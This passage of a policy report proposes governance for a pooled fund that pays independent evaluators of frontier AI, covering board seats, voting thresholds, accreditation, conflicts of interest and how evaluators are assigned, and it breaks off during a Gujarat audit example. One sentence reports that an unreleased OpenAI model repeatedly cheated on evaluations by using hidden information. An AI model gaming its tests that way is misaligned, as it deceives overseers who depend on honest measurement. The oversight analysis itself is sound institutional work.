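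Scientists can judge whether a proposed test would answer its intended question. Without them, the other members would have to rely on the developers for technical advice, so there is a strong reason to give scientists a vote. Their interests are less obvious than a developer's, but university researchers may want grants from the fund or favour the methods they built their careers on. Some scientists also have money at stake. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who come from AI companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time.

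Banning everyone who has worked in industry would leave few candidates, because expertise in testing frontier models has increasingly moved into private companies, as Nguyen and colleagues find. The fund could instead require candidates to disclose shares and grants. Political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A scientist who expects AI to cause a catastrophe would spend the budget differently from one who considers that fear a distraction, and neither could remove the conflict by selling shares. The appointing authority could address this by choosing scientists who disagree with each other.

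### Civil society and the case for tripartism

Consumer organisations, civil rights groups and trade unions could alert the board to harms that developers and security agencies overlook, such as loss of privacy or jobs. They would also make the fund's reports more credible to people who distrust both the companies and the government.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the classic argument for giving such groups real power in their article *Tripartism* (1991). A regulator and a firm that deal with each other repeatedly can both gain by cooperating instead of fighting over every breach. But the same closeness makes it easier for the firm to capture the regulator, which then starts to serve the firm's interests. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would have all the regulator's information, a seat at the negotiations and the same right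 to take the firm to court. If the regulator let the firm off too lightly, the group could expose the deal or sue, so the firm would gain less from winning over the regulator. Rival groups could compete for the seat, which would discourage the group holding it from becoming too friendly with the firm.

The example fund would adopt only part of this scheme. Civil society would have three votes out of 13 and no right to sue. Giving it full information would also be difficult, because an evaluation report can contain details that would help an attacker. Nguyen and colleagues suggest separating public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details. Civil society directors could read the confidential findings under a duty of secrecy, so they could not share them with their own organisations. This weakens the threat of exposure that Ayres and Braithwaite rely on. A right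 to publish a dissent without the sensitive details would restore some of that threat.

The usual objection to giving public-interest groups board seats is that they lack money and technical staff. A developer can have engineers and lawyers prepare its director for every meeting, while a civil rights group may have one person who follows AI part-time. That person could vote but would struggle to challenge a developer's claim that a test is impossible. These groups are also unelected, and their donors may influence what they campaign for.

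The fund could pay for the staff that civil society members lack. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American non-profit that funds comparisons of medical treatments, must by law give patient and consumer representatives the support and resources to participate effectively. If the example fund spent 1 per cent of its budget this way, each of its three civil society members would have $200,000 a year for technical advice. That could pay for someone to check a developer's claims before a vote, though it would not match the developer's resources.

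### Levy payers and evaluators

Developers know which models they plan to release, how much staff time a test would take and how to give an evaluator access without exposing trade secrets. They also have good reason to object when the fund wastes their money. In a voluntary fund, they might demand votes as a condition of joining.

Some proposals would allow industry votes as long as they remain a minority. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an AI standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a public majority is not enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest of their own, and the board then drifts away from public priorities.

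The main argument against giving developers a vote is that they would help decide how closely their own products are examined. All five levy payers would benefit from a smaller budget and easier tests. They are also competitors, so a director from Developer A might support a demanding test for Developer B. With three seats for five levy payers, two developers would have no vote on matters that affect them, while their rivals would. A voluntary fund may have to offer votes despite these risks to keep its contributors, but a compulsory fund does not. It can ask developers for their technical knowledge without giving them a vote.

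Evaluators on the board would have an even more direct interest, because they would be awarding work to themselves. An evaluator could recuse itself from decisions about its own contracts, but it could still vote for entry requirements that keep out new competitors, testing priorities that suit its specialism, or higher rates of pay. Kalkar and colleagues would keep evaluators out of the fund's governance, and would also bar companies that sell testing infrastructure from voting on awards.

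Evaluators' experience is still valuable. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed a consortium of evaluators and developers, partly because evaluators were not dividing their effort well among different risks. Members of such a forum could share methods and reduce duplication without having to vote on how to divide $60 million among themselves.

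### Seats for industry at the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute

PCORI shows how a legislature can give industry a fixed minority of the votes. Congress authorised the institute in 2010 and finances it through a trust fund, which receives a fee on health insurers and on employers that run their own health plans. Drug and device makers do not pay that fee as manufacturers, but they have a stake in the institute's studies, which can show that an expensive product works no better than a cheap one. Insurers, employers and manufacturers all have seats on the board. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* divides the seats as follows.

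| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Patients and health care consumers | 3 |
| Physicians and other providers | 7: four physicians, including at least one surgeon, plus a nurse, an integrative health practitioner and a hospital representative |
| Private payers | 3 to 5, including at least one for insurers and one for employers that run their own plans |
| Makers of drugs, devices and diagnostics | 3 |
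| Quality improvement or independent health service researchers | 1 |
| Federal or state government | 2 |
| Heads of two federal health research agencies, or their designees | 2 |

The board has between 21 and 23 members, of whom six to eight represent private payers or manufacturers. These two groups often disagree. Evidence that a cheaper treatment works as well as a more expensive one helps insurers and hurts the maker of the expensive one. An AI developer would be both payer and manufacturer, because it pays the levy and makes the product under test. Three developers on a board would have more interests in common than three insurers and three manufacturers do.

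The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), appoints every board member except the two agency heads and chooses the chair and vice-chair. The Comptroller General must consider candidates' conflicts of interest and disclose them. A member has a "real conflict" if they or a close relative could receive any direct financial benefit from a study's findings, or more than $10,000 a year from companies whose products the institute is studying. Existing shareholdings count towards the $10,000 limit. Members with a real conflict must stay out of the related decisions. The institute must publish the type, nature and size of members' conflicts on its website. Its board and staff may not accept gifts.

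Industry members hold a minority of the seats but could still be a majority at a meeting. A quorum is a majority of the members, so a board of 21 can meet with 11 present. If those 11 included all six industry members, industry would outnumber the others six to five. Industry could also have a majority at a meeting of a 23-member board with eight industry members, where the quorum is 12. The split between insurers and manufacturers makes a joint vote less likely, but an evaluation fund could not count on a similar split among developers.

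Congress can also change the balance. In 2019 it raised the maximum number of private payers from three to five and left patients and consumers with three seats.

### No seats for funders at the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit founded in 1980, studies the effects of air pollution. Its main programme is funded in roughly equal shares by the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers, but nobody affiliated with either may sit on HEI's board. The sponsors do, however, approve the directors, according to HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025). The board then appoints the scientific committees without asking the sponsors, according to an HEI presentation.

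One committee selects studies through open competition and oversees the work. A separate committee reviews the finished reports and publishes a commentary with each. The separation matters because people who chose a study have a reason to defend it. The sponsors can suggest research topics, but the committees make the final choice.

HEI's design faced a hard test in the late 1990s. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years and found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. In 1997 the EPA used this study and a larger one, based on American Cancer Society data, to justify new limits on fine particles in the air. Industry representatives and members of Congress demanded the original data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent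 reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later did the same.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the institute kept the interested parties at a distance. Its board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the project and excluded anyone who had been affiliated with the original studies, but it did not automatically exclude people who had taken a public position on the new limits. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published criticisms of this research.

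Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel judged their qualifications and then looked for conflicts, such as close collaboration with the original researchers or advocacy research on the new limits. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. An advisory board with members from industry, government, universities and non-governmental organisations commented on the plan and early progress. The original researchers supplied their data and could publish a response, but took no part in the new analysis. A special panel of HEI review committee members and some outside experts then assessed the results.

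Krewski's team audited a sample of the data, repeated the calculations and estimated a 28 per cent increase in the death rate, close to the Harvard study's original 26. For the Cancer Society study, it found 18 per cent, compared with the original 17. The team also tried many other statistical models and still found a link between fine particles and deaths, but the link was weaker when the models included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The reviewers warned that no single study of this kind could prove that air pollution causes deaths.

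HEI published a result that supported stricter limits while taking about half its money from makers and sellers of vehicles and engines. This is good evidence that its design can withstand pressure from funders, but it is only one case, and these companies may not have had the most to lose. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes the findings as costly for operators of fossil-fuel power plants. The result also suited the EPA, the other main sponsor, which had already relied on the original studies.

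HEI's two sponsors want different things, so each has a reason to reject a director who favours the other. If levy payers alone financed an evaluation fund, no sponsor with opposing interests would check them, and a right to approve directors would let them keep out critics. The fund could copy HEI's ban on affiliated directors and its separate review committee without copying its sponsors' right to approve directors. Vedal belonged to HEI's standing review committee while he sat on the panel that oversaw the project, and an evaluation fund could improve on HEI's separation by prohibiting such overlaps.

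The procedure would also need to be much faster. More than three years passed between Harvard's request in April 1997 and publication in July 2000, including several months spent appointing the panel and choosing a team. An evaluation fund would need its committees in place before a developer announced a model.

Britain has gone further and left commissioning to public bodies. Gambling companies used to make voluntary donations, mostly to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment, prevention and research. Since April 2025 they have had to pay a levy to the Gambling Commission. The National Health Service now commissions treatment in England, a unit of the health department leads on prevention there, and UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, runs the main research programme. The companies have no vote on how these bodies spend the money. For AI, a government testing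 institute could hire the evaluators, which would avoid having payers on the board. But ministers would have more influence over the choice of evaluators than with an arm's-length fund.

### How many allies would the payers need?

The levy payers' power would depend on more than their number of seats. With all 13 members of the example board present, a simple majority is seven votes, so the three payers would need four allies either to pass a proposal or to block one.

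Some boards require a two-thirds vote for important decisions because they believe broad agreement protects minorities. On a board of 13, a proposal would need nine votes, so any five members could block it, and the three payers would need only two allies to do so. If two members other than the payers were absent and the rule applied to those present, a proposal would need eight of 11 votes. Four members could then block it, so the payers would need only one ally. The table assumes that all three payers attend and that nobody abstains.

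| Members present | Voting rule | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to block | Allies payers need to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Simple majority | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 13 | Two-thirds | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 11 | Simple majority of those present | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 11 | Two-thirds of those present | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | Two-thirds of all 13 members | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Simple majority of those present | 4 | 4 | 1 |
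| 7 | Two-thirds of those present | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Requiring votes from two-thirds of the whole board, including absent members, makes the problem worse. If only 11 members attended, a proposal would still need nine votes, so the three payers could block it on their own. A low quorum is also dangerous, because at a meeting of seven the payers would need only one ally to pass or block anything by simple majority.

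A supermajority rule favours whoever benefits from inaction, which usually means the developers if the board needs two-thirds to commission an evaluation or approve a budget. The board should therefore be able to start an evaluation by simple majority, but it could require two-thirds to cancel one, delay a report or cut the reserve for repeat evaluations. The payers would then need six allies to stop work the board had already approved. If members could not agree on a new budget, the old one could continue.

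A quorum of 11 would be too high, because the three members who represent levy payers could prevent a meeting by staying away. The fund could instead count only the other ten members towards the quorum and require, for example, eight of them to attend. The payers' absence could not then stop a meeting, and they would never hold more than three votes in 11.

### Appointment and terms of office

These calculations assume that the other ten members are independent of the developers. If one politician appointed all ten, developers could lobby for four sympathetic regulators, scientists or campaigners and reach a majority of seven without gaining any more seats themselves. Who appoints the members therefore matters at least as much as which groups get seats.

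PCORI's arrangement keeps most appointments away from the President by giving them to the Comptroller General, who works for Congress, serves a single 15-year term and cannot be reappointed. However, *Bowsher v. Synar* barred the Comptroller General from exercising executive power. PCORI only commissions research and cannot tell insurers what to cover. A fund would be in a similar position if it only commissioned evaluations and left another agency to collect the levy and enforce access. The GAO would still be a less impartial reviewer of the fund if its head, the Comptroller General, had appointed the board. PCORI already has this problem, because the Comptroller General must review its research processes at least every five years.

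A fund could instead divide the appointments so that no single person or body chooses seven members. The Comptroller General might pick the four scientists from a list drawn up by a national academy of sciences, while a committee of legislators picks the civil society members from nominations by several organisations. The regulators' seats could come with their office. Developers would then have to win over several appointing authorities, each with its own candidates. If the GAO chose the scientists, someone else should conduct the periodic review.

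Long, staggered terms are meant to prevent a new government from replacing the whole board at once. PCORI's members serve six-year terms, with a limit of two. According to *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) Governing Board*, the first members received terms of two, four or six years so that about a third of the terms would end every two years.

If the President appointed every member of the example fund's board, staggered terms alone would not stop one President from choosing a majority. With 13 members and six-year terms, four or five seats would come up every two years, so a President would fill eight or nine in a four-year term. Dividing the power to appoint members gives the fund better protection.

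A board member who wants a second term has a reason to please whoever can grant it. GAO (2024) announced eight appointments to PCORI's board, seven of them for second terms. Reappointment keeps experienced members on the board, but a single term of six or seven years would remove the incentive to please the appointer.

PCORI's members may stay on after their terms end until their successors take over. This prevents vacancies from leaving the board without a quorum, but it puts the members who stay on in a weak position, because the appointing authority can replace them at any time. The fund could limit these extensions to six months. If the appointing authority still had not acted by then, the remaining members could choose a temporary replacement from the original list of nominees.

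### Removal, recusal and advice

A board member who votes for an unwelcome evaluation needs some protection from dismissal. The law on PCORI has no clause on removing board members. At Meta's Oversight Board, a separate group of trustees with fixed terms must consent before a member's contract can end, according to Kalkar and colleagues. An evaluation fund could similarly require its appointing authority to get a second body's consent, and to show misconduct, incapacity or repeated absence, before removing a member.

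American courts might not enforce those limits if the fund exercised executive power. The law could still make dismissal less useful by requiring published reasons and a replacement from the same list of nominees, so that whoever removed a critic could not simply appoint a friend.

Recusal means a member with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. The fund could be stricter than PCORI and require recusal for a financial interest of any size. Kalkar and colleagues endorse such a rule for individual evaluators, who should not examine a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. A board member with the same conflict should not vote on that company's evaluation either.

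Recusal works well for a scientist who owns shares in one developer, but less well for the developers' own representatives. Developer A's director could leave when the board discussed Developer A's model, but the rivals' directors would remain and might go easy on the model in the hope of similar treatment for their own. All three payers would also have a conflict whenever the board discussed the budget or the general testing rules. Excluding them from all these decisions would make their seats almost useless to them, but letting them take part would mean that recusal failed where their interests are most closely aligned.

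Recusals can also change the result of a vote. Suppose two scientists have to withdraw because they own shares in a developer. If a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present, the payers would again need only one ally to block it. The fund could appoint substitute scientists in advance so that conflicts of interest don't reduce the number of independent votes.

The levy payers in a compulsory fund would be better placed on an advisory committee than on the board. All five could have seats, so they would no longer compete for three places on the board. The committee could comment on costs, security and whether a test is technically feasible. HEI's advisory board for the reanalysis had a similar role, and PCORI may invite technical experts from manufacturers onto the panels that advise on particular studies. Without the payers, the board would have ten voting members and could tie, so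 the fund might add an eleventh from civil society.

The committee would still give developers influence, especially if other board members found the technical material hard to follow. If the committee put its advice in writing and the advice were published with sensitive details removed, outside experts could challenge it. The board could set a deadline for comments and explain any change it made in response. Committee members should not see confidential information about a rival's model or draft findings about any model. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft about its own model through a separate procedure.

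## Which evaluators should be eligible for the fund's work?

A pooled evaluation fund needs a list of evaluators it can hire. To join, an organisation would have to be competent in the risk area it wants to examine, keep confidential material secure, and be independent of the developers it evaluates. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so applying these requirements strictly could leave the fund with almost nobody to hire.

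### Competence, security and independence

The fund should approve evaluators for particular risk areas, because competence in one does not carry over to another. SecureBio's work in biology, for example, is little evidence that it could test a model's hacking ability. Testing in some areas also requires expensive materials. One evaluator said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that to test responsibly for the ability to exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten could cost $1 million, or 13 per cent of what an average evaluator in the example fund receives in a year.

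Past work is the most obvious evidence of an evaluator's competence, but if the fund required experience with unreleased models, developers would decide who qualified, because only they can give access to those models. Past work can also look more rigorous than it was. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. It had run informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the companies.

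A practical test would be fairer to newcomers. Assessors could give each applicant a model with a known flaw and see whether the applicant finds it. Medical laboratories take a similar test when they analyse samples whose contents the assessor knows. For written methods, assessors could use the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. But the science is immature, so an approved evaluator may use the best available methods and still be wrong. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

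The security test matters because evaluators may hold unreleased models, internal documents and descriptions of weaknesses. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within METR. Even so, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year, including the theft in March of a key for using publicly available models, and said it believed the attackers had reached no sensitive information. The fund should look at how an evaluator responded to an attack rather than exclude every evaluator that reported one, because evaluators would then stop reporting attacks.

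A security certificate is easier to check, but it takes time to get. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes a security strategy aligned with ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, but Apollo was still working towards formal certification. A fund that required the certificate then would have turned Apollo away. A fund could instead ask for ordinary precautions for tests of public models, and a certificate or an inspection for tests of unreleased ones.

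METR and Apollo also approach independence differently. METR refuses payment from AI companies. Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate, because it believes evaluators deserve fair compensation until better funding mechanisms exist. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. If the fund excluded every evaluator that had ever charged a developer, it would exclude Apollo for working under the arrangement the fund is meant to replace. It could instead admit such evaluators on condition that they stop taking fees from levy payers by a set date.

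### AEF-1 and the September 2026 letter

Evaluators that adopt AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, answer questions about how they worked and what conflicts of interest they have. SecureBio disclosed its four days with the Astra model in one of these answers. Readers could then see the time limit, but SecureBio had already narrowed its assessment to fit it. A fund could require AEF-1 answers with every report.

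AI Evaluator Forum's public letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets out five conditions for evaluators who work inside frontier companies. A contract between the fund and an evaluator would not bind developers, so they would have to accept their share of the conditions when joining a voluntary fund, or a law would have to impose it.

| Condition in the letter | What the fund could enforce in the evaluator's contract | What would need the developer's agreement or a law |
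|---|---|---|
| Independence, editorial control and disclosure of conflicts | Bans on ownership by a frontier company, other significant business with it, and pay that depends on findings; a duty to disclose conflicts | No right for the developer to edit the report |
| Several evaluators with different views and expertise | A duty to explain where evaluators disagree; the fund can also hire more than one | Access for more than one evaluator; freedom to report disagreements with company staff |
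| Transparency about methods, findings, access and terms | A duty to publish | Narrow non-disclosure agreements; direct contact with the company's board; redactions only for limited reasons and a limited time |
| Protection from retaliation | Continued funding after a critical report | No retaliatory lawsuits |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | A duty to state what access the evaluator received | The access itself |

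The fund could therefore enforce most of the independence condition on its own, but it would have to define "significant" business. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies would probably count under any sensible definition, which would make Accenture ineligible to evaluate Anthropic. The letter's demand for employee-level access applies to embedded evaluators, and evaluators could run a short biology test with less access.

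Transparency depends much more on the developer. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's assessments. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, in a lower tier of the same programme, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio might pass all three eligibility tests and still produce a report that Anthropic could block, so the fund should check the terms of each job as well as the evaluator.

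### Accreditation and commissioning

One body could accredit organisations as fit to evaluate and another could commission them for particular jobs, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. These decisions are separate because an accredited biology evaluator could still be wrong for the next biology job if it is busy, has just worked for the developer involved or lacks a skill the job requires.

The case for separating accreditation from commissioning rests on the fund's incentives. A fund that urgently needs an evaluator might lower its standards to fill the job. It could also exclude a critic by finding a technical reason to withdraw the critic's accreditation. If another body controlled accreditation, the critic would stay on the list and outsiders could ask why the fund never hired it. The fund also has a reason to overlook poor work by an evaluator it chose. Partnership on AI, a non-profit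 that brings together companies and civil society groups, recommends that overseeing bodies regularly reassess competence, keep public registers, handle complaints and publish disciplinary outcomes. An accreditor with no part in hiring could do this more freely.

The case of Scale AI shows why accreditation needs regular review. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's main business was supplying AI training data. Four months later, Meta bought 49 per cent of the company and hired its chief executive. An evaluator partly owned by a frontier developer would fail any serious independence test, so a change of ownership should suspend accreditation automatically.

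Separation has drawbacks in such a small field. The two bodies would compete for the same few experts, and an evaluator with 30 staff would have to satisfy both, perhaps in addition to a state that designates IVOs. The fund's accreditor could accept a state's findings on competence but would need to check independence itself, because developers usually pay IVOs directly. The accreditor could stay small, since it would have only a few dozen organisations to review and could review each one every two or three years.

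### The supply of evaluators

METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. The $71 million that CNBC reported for six months of 2026 is more than five times METR's total contributions in 2024, though the comparison is imperfect because donors may pay commitments over several years. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the new money. A fund that paid more might therefore raise salaries without getting many more evaluations done.

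Most of the other established evaluators are small non-profits, such as SecureBio and Transluce. Commercial firms can expand faster. Vals AI, for example, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026. But it specialises in benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, so the fund would need evidence that it could also assess catastrophic risks. Accenture has a far larger workforce, but a big consulting firm is likely to have other business with AI developers, so the firms with the most spare capacity may also have the most conflicts of interest.

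Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI research lab at the Wharton business school, told CNBC that the ecosystem was "not robust enough right now." Universities and government institutes could add to it, as Reuel suggested to NPR. But a government institute that regulates a developer would have interests of its own.

### Shared donors and careers

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluators can depend on the industry even when no developer pays them. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, many of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Those charities set up evaluators, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. He argues that passing the money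 through a non-profit does not remove the influence.

METR's own disclosures support much of this account. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded the organisation. METR disclosed in one report that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had "close personal relationships" with company employees. It lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funding sources. That fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction, but the rule on its website does not mention investors.

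Some of Bak-Coleman's other evidence is weaker. He points out that Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are both evaluators, so this shows a tie within the field, not to a developer. It would matter most if the fund hired Transluce to check METR's work. Bak-Coleman's other main example, Page Hedley, did advise OpenAI, but he now runs Guidelight, which the September letter lists as an AI standards organisation. METR's donors also include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, so its money does not all come through the network Bak-Coleman describes. But METR's donor list gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell which donors it depends on.

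The main reply is that people with expertise usually have past ties too. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that experts have probably crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. Evaluators can also cite their conduct as evidence. METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by using hidden information. One critical finding cannot show how many others an evaluator softened, but it is evidence against the idea that METR simply protects the companies.

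Another reply is that many of these donors pay for evaluations because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they might prefer alarming results to reassuring ones. This weakens the claim that evaluators serve the industry, but it gives developers reason to complain that evaluators are biased against them.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to say that former employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that he is concerned with the structure and whether the public will trust it. On public trust, he uses the test in METR's own policy, which is whether full disclosure would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but the accreditor should apply it, because METR's staff are poorly placed to apply it to themselves.

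A pooled fund would reduce some evaluators' need for donors more than others'. An average evaluator would receive $7.5 million from the example fund, which is about a tenth of METR's new commitments, so METR would still rely heavily on its donors. A small evaluator might get almost all of its money from the fund. Staff at both would still have ties to friends and past employers, which the fund would have to manage through conflict-of-interest rules.

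### Conflict rules that leave enough evaluators

Suppose that seven of the example fund's eight evaluators have some tie to a levy payer. Two sell consulting services to Developer A, and one earns 40 per cent of its income from Developer B. Three employ people who left a levy payer within the past two years. Another relies on a donor who owns shares in Developer C. Excluding every evaluator with a tie would leave only one to do $60 million of work, and that evaluator might not cover biology or hacking.

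A narrower rule would exclude an evaluator only from jobs involving the developer it is tied to, and would recuse the recent leavers individually. Six evaluators could then examine Developer A, seven could examine Developer B or C, and all eight could examine the other two developers. But the three evaluators with commercial ties might be too harsh on their customers' rivals. If the fund barred them from all its work, it would have five evaluators for most developers and four for Developer C. Those numbers are still workable, but they could fall to one or none in a specialised field. These exclusions would also leave fewer evaluators in any random draw.

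The accreditor needs a disclosure register to apply such rules. Each evaluator would list its large donors and investors, any stakes they hold in levy payers, its other contracts, and its staff's shares and previous employers. It would also report the market value of any free computing and model access it receives, because these can matter as much as money. Evaluators could disclose personal relationships to the accreditor in confidence, with only a general description made public. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but they cannot tell how much a conflict changed the findings, so serious conflicts have to lead to exclusion.

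A limit on the share of an evaluator's income that comes from any one developer would catch dependence that builds up across contracts that each look harmless. The international ethics code for accountants offers a benchmark. If a listed company provides more than 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm's work needs extra review, and after five years the firm must normally stop being the auditor. A percentage limit is hardest on small evaluators, because a single $400,000 contract would put an organisation with an income of $2 million over 15 per cent. The fund could give new evaluators two years to comply and count its own payments separately, since developers do not control them.

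Share ownership needs a stricter rule, because a critical report could directly cost the owner money. Apollo already recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. The fund could require this of every evaluator and apply it to immediate family too, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. Former employees who cannot yet sell their shares would stay off their old employer's evaluations until they could. The accreditor should also check who owns each evaluator, because a venture capital firm that invests in an evaluator may also own part of a developer.

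A cooling-off rule might require an evaluator's employees to wait two years before examining a former employer. Barnes would meet this requirement, since she left OpenAI well before 2024. The rule would also protect developers from people with a grievance. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees over their handling of sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Either man might be a capable evaluator, but OpenAI could reasonably object if he examined its models a month after being fired.

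Staff moves from evaluators to developers are harder to control. A tester who hopes for a job at Developer A has a reason to be lenient, but California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a new employer. American audit law avoids this problem by restricting the audit firm instead of the employee. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, the firm cannot audit that company. The fund could similarly exclude an evaluator from Developer A's work for a year after Developer A hires one of its lead testers. Developer A could abuse this rule by hiring a lead tester from an evaluator it wanted to avoid, so the accreditor would need the power to waive it.

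Strict eligibility rules are easier to apply when there are more evaluators to choose from. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, invited proposals on AI evaluation until April 2025, including from people who wanted to start new organisations. It expected most grants to be between $200,000 and $5 million over six months to two years. If the example fund spent 5 per cent of its budget on similar grants, it could give six new evaluators $500,000 each every year. It could look for them in university departments, cybersecurity firms and safety consultancies from other industries, where people have fewer ties to AI developers.

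New evaluators would need time to learn. They would learn fastest by working alongside an established evaluator, although this would create more ties within the field. Until enough of them qualified, the fund could grant temporary exemptions to experts with minor conflicts of interest. It should publish each exemption with its reason and an end date, so that a shortage of evaluators is not used to justify weak rules indefinitely.

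## Who should assign evaluators to developers, and by what rule?

Once a pooled evaluation fund has a list of eligible evaluators, someone must decide which evaluator examines which developer. Evaluators have a reason to please whoever decides, because the assignments determine how much work they get. A fund that takes this decision away from developers must therefore choose carefully who makes it instead.

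### Five assignment rules

A fund could let developers choose their evaluators, have its own staff choose, ask evaluators to bid, draw lots, or rotate evaluators after a fixed term. Rotation only limits how long an assignment lasts, so the fund would also need a rule for choosing the next evaluator.

| Rule | How it works | Whom evaluators have reason to please | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
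| Developer's choice | The developer picks from an approved list and the fund pays | The developer | Evaluators can compete by being lenient |
| Staff selection | The fund's staff pick the evaluator they think fits the job | The fund's staff | Staff can steer work away from critics |
| Competitive tender | Evaluators bid with a plan and a price | Whoever scores the bids | It takes time, and low prices can mean thin testing |
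| Random draw | The fund draws lots among eligible evaluators | Nobody, if the list is fair | Careful evaluators get no more work than careless ones |
| Rotation | The evaluator hands over after a fixed term | Whoever awards its next job | The evaluator's knowledge of the developer is lost |

Letting each developer choose its own evaluator is quick, and the developer can pick people its security staff already trust. But an evaluator that offends one of the example fund's five levy payers could lose a fifth of its possible work, and more if the others avoid it too. A developer with a safe model might choose a strict evaluator to impress its customers, but the developer with the most to hide would have no such reason.

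The fund's staff could match skills to jobs better than a lottery could, because they would know which evaluator had just built the right test and which was too busy. However, staff have preferences of their own. They might favour evaluators who deliver on time and avoid disputes, or, if critics accused the fund of never finding anything, evaluators who produce alarming results. Requiring staff to explain their choices in writing would help, but evaluators differ in so many ways that staff could justify almost any single choice.

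A tender makes evaluators compete on their methods. It suits a six-month research project but works badly when a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Evaluators also need details of an unreleased model to write a good plan, so the losing bidders would learn some of the developer's secrets. A fund could instead hold one tender every two years to agree on methods and prices, and assign individual jobs another way.

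Under a random draw, an evaluator has the same chance of getting the next job regardless of what it wrote in its last report. This prevents the developer from rewarding leniency with more work and the fund's staff from punishing criticism by withholding it. But the draw doesn't reward quality either, so the fund needs another way to check and reward accuracy. Lobbying would also shift to the list of eligible evaluators, because anyone who can remove a critic from the list can keep it out of the draw.

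Rotation gives evaluators a different reason to be honest, because an evaluator near the end of its term has no renewal to protect and knows its successor may find whatever it missed. If developers choose the successor, though, evaluators still benefit from a reputation for leniency. The Indian state of Gujarat limited how long an auditor could stay with the same plant, but its audits were still unreliable.

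### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

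Auditors, plants and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

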